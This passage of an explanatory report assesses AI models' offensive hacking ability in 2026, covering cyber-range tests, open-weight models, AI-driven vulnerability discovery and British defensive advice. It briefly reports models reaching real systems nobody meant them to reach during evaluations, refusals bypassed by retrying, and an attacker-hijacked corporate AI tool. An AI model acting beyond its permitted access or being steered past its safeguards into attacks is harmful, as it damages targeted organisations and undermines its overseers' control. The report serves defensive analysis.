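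Some of the differences from real networks probably made the range harder. It had no cloud services, no employees who might make mistakes and no forgotten old equipment, all of which give attackers openings. It was also small. These differences don't justify simply adjusting the result up or down. AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling" because larger budgets, better supporting software or human guidance could improve it.

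The lack of defenders is the most important gap. GPT-6 Astra is much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at breaking in, but on Irregular's challenges in avoiding detection it scored 52% to Sol's 51%. A watchful security team might therefore stop many of these attacks, but not every organisation has one. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) describes tests in which human specialists from CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, took over the networks of two organisations that run critical infrastructure. One organisation's security team detected and contained the first intrusion, while the other noticed nothing. Two cases can't show how common this is, but they do show that some real networks also lack an effective defence.

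Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets. This can be reconciled with AISI's result if current models can defeat good but incomplete defences. "Hardened" has no fixed meaning, and Zero Energy lacked at least one important protection.

This distinction matters for OpenAI's safety rating. OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability "Critical" if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra that rating at launch, and AISI considers its own results consistent with the rating for both Astra models. The Zero Energy results are good evidence for the second criterion but little evidence about the first, because Zero Energy is a single simulated company.

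AISI tested these models with their hacking safeguards switched off, as in the comparison with Kimi K3. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden hacking help, it found that Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each request had an independent chance of getting through, someone who tried ten would have a 59% chance of getting at least one answer. One answer is far from a finished attack. OpenAI also monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to those it considers risky, so misuse would be easier with a model that lacks such controls.

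### When open models catch up

Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and remove its safeguards. The developer cannot monitor its use, ban a user or take the model back. Defenders therefore have roughly as long to prepare as open-weight models take to match the best closed ones.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag between leading open-weight models and the frontier at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, performed about as well on narrow tasks as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the cyber ranges, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro was about five months behind on narrow tasks, but on the range called The Last Ones it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which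 was seven months older and had not been a leading hacking model.

Lyptus found a delay of 5.7 months, in the middle of that range. AISI treats its comparison on cyber ranges as weaker evidence than the one on narrow tasks because it has few cyber ranges. AISI may also have slightly underestimated the open models, since it made no special effort to get their best performance.

If the delay stays at 4 to 7 months, an open model similar in ability to GPT-6.2 Astra, which was released in November 2026, would appear between March and June 2027. AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made. One reason for doubt is that in July Kimi K3 still could not write a complete exploit in the government's test. The NCSC nevertheless expects open models to reach comparable hacking ability during 2027, according to KBY Technologies'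 *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

Most would-be attackers will be able to afford these models. At advertised prices, a 100-million-token run on a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 runs with the DeepSeek model for the price of one with Opus, though repetition helps only if the model has some chance of success. Safeguards were not a great obstacle either. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but AISI got past the refusals by retrying a few times.

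Open models probably help criminals with modest skills most, because a closed model's developer would block them. Governments with expert hackers already have much of the ability these models provide. Defenders can also use open models to look for flaws in their own systems, which is particularly useful for organisations that cannot send confidential code to an outside company.

### More flaws found, and few fixed

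Outside the laboratory, AI has so far had a more visible effect on finding software flaws than on attacks. Researchers and companies recorded more than 100,000 vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for all of 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI.

Attackers still use only about 1.4% of these flaws. That share has barely changed while the total number of flaws has doubled, so the number of exploited flaws has doubled too. At 1.4%, attackers would exploit about 1,400 out of 100,000 flaws.

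British officials see no matching rise in exploitation so far. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that they still expect many more incidents soon. Attackers can use a wider range of flaws without carrying out more attacks, so both accounts could be right. They may just have more flaws to choose from. Victims also take time to discover and report break-ins, so the figures for late 2026 may still rise.

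Repairs are far behind discoveries. VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI and counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that software maintainers had received, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. By that count, maintainers had fixed only about 4%. Some of the unfixed flaws had probably been reported only recently, but many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers, who now receive reports much faster than they can check and fix them.

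Larger projects can keep up better. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on many of the world's servers, had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month. Even then, users are protected from these flaws only after they install the update.

### Attacks that involved AI

The biggest recent theft shows how hard it is to judge what AI contributed to an attack. In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and The Record reported that the FBI blamed North Korea. Futurism reported that Binance's investigation found months of preparation, including fake job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool.

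The tool belonged to Binance. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the security executive Ori Segal argued that nothing else about the attack was new and that the attackers needed no AI for the other steps. If he is right, the theft shows that a company's AI tools can be a weakness, but it is poor evidence that models can carry out such attacks themselves.

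Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that during security evaluations in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real systems that nobody had meant them to reach. Most used basic means, such as exposed login details. These incidents are stronger evidence than tests on a cyber range that models can get into real computers, but they reflect the owners' carelessness as much as the models' skill, and none shows a model defeating a well-defended organisation.

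The public record of attacks is incomplete because investigators often can't tell whether a person or a model wrote a malicious program, and companies don't report every break-in. The lack of a clear wave of AI attacks is therefore only limited evidence that such attacks are rare. It is still some evidence that attackers don't immediately turn every new ability into damage. Criminals also have to choose targets, move stolen money and avoid arrest, and a model that finds flaws quickly helps little with those tasks.

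### Who gains more

Researchers have long disagreed about whether AI favours attack or defence. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected nine arguments for each side from earlier work, so listing arguments will not settle the matter.

Dave Chismon, a senior technical official at the NCSC, argues that attackers will gain more for now because they can use AI more freely. He builds on security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that all offensive problems are technical. Attackers can let a model act on its own and lose little if it crashes the victim's computers. A company that lets a model change its network risks causing the disruption it wants to prevent, so it needs tests, approvals and someone to take responsibility. Attackers also need only one opening, while defenders have to maintain every system they own.

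Defenders have advantages of their own. They can read their own source code and test their systems as often as they like without hiding. Companies can also give trusted defenders access to their best models first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Most importantly, a patch removes a flaw for every user who installs it. If AI finds old flaws faster than programmers create new ones, and people install the patches, attackers will eventually have fewer flaws to exploit.

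The disagreement is therefore partly about time. Both sides can find flaws quickly and cheaply, but only defenders have to repair them, and repair still depends on people. Until repair speeds up, the argument that attackers have the advantage is stronger, especially for old or neglected systems. Horne similarly attributes the danger to vulnerabilities that organisations have tolerated for too long, which AI can now find in great numbers, rather than to new kinds of attack. The longer-term outcome depends on whether models become as good at producing safe repairs as they already are at finding flaws, and whether organisations become able to install those repairs as quickly as models find the flaws.

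### The British advice of December 2026

The NCSC responded to Zero Energy on the day AISI published the result. Peter Haigh argues in the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in AI changes the risk for every organisation. According to KBY Technologies, the NCSC considers it "possible – perhaps likely" that the newest models could break into some British company networks, particularly those that do not meet the government's basic security standards. It thinks defenders could probably detect such attacks, and it warns against concluding that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

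Its first recommendation is to disconnect any system that does not need to be on the internet. Organisations should put many of the remaining systems behind a login or a private network, monitor them continuously, and install security updates within hours instead of days. They should replace or remove old internet-facing systems that they cannot update, scan or monitor, and until then assume that someone may already have broken into them.

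For the rest of the network, the NCSC recommends replacing passwords with passkeys, which are secrets stored on the user's device, or adding a second login check where passkeys are not possible. It also recommends keeping tested backups, rehearsing the response to an attack, and removing software that no longer receives updates. Any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date.

The NCSC acknowledges that little of this is new. These measures also protect against human attackers, so they are worthwhile even if the forecasts for AI are wrong. The advice to update within hours will be the hardest to follow, because a faulty update can stop a hospital or factory from working, and many small organisations have nobody on duty to install updates. Removing a system from the internet takes effort only once, and it protects against flaws that nobody has found yet.
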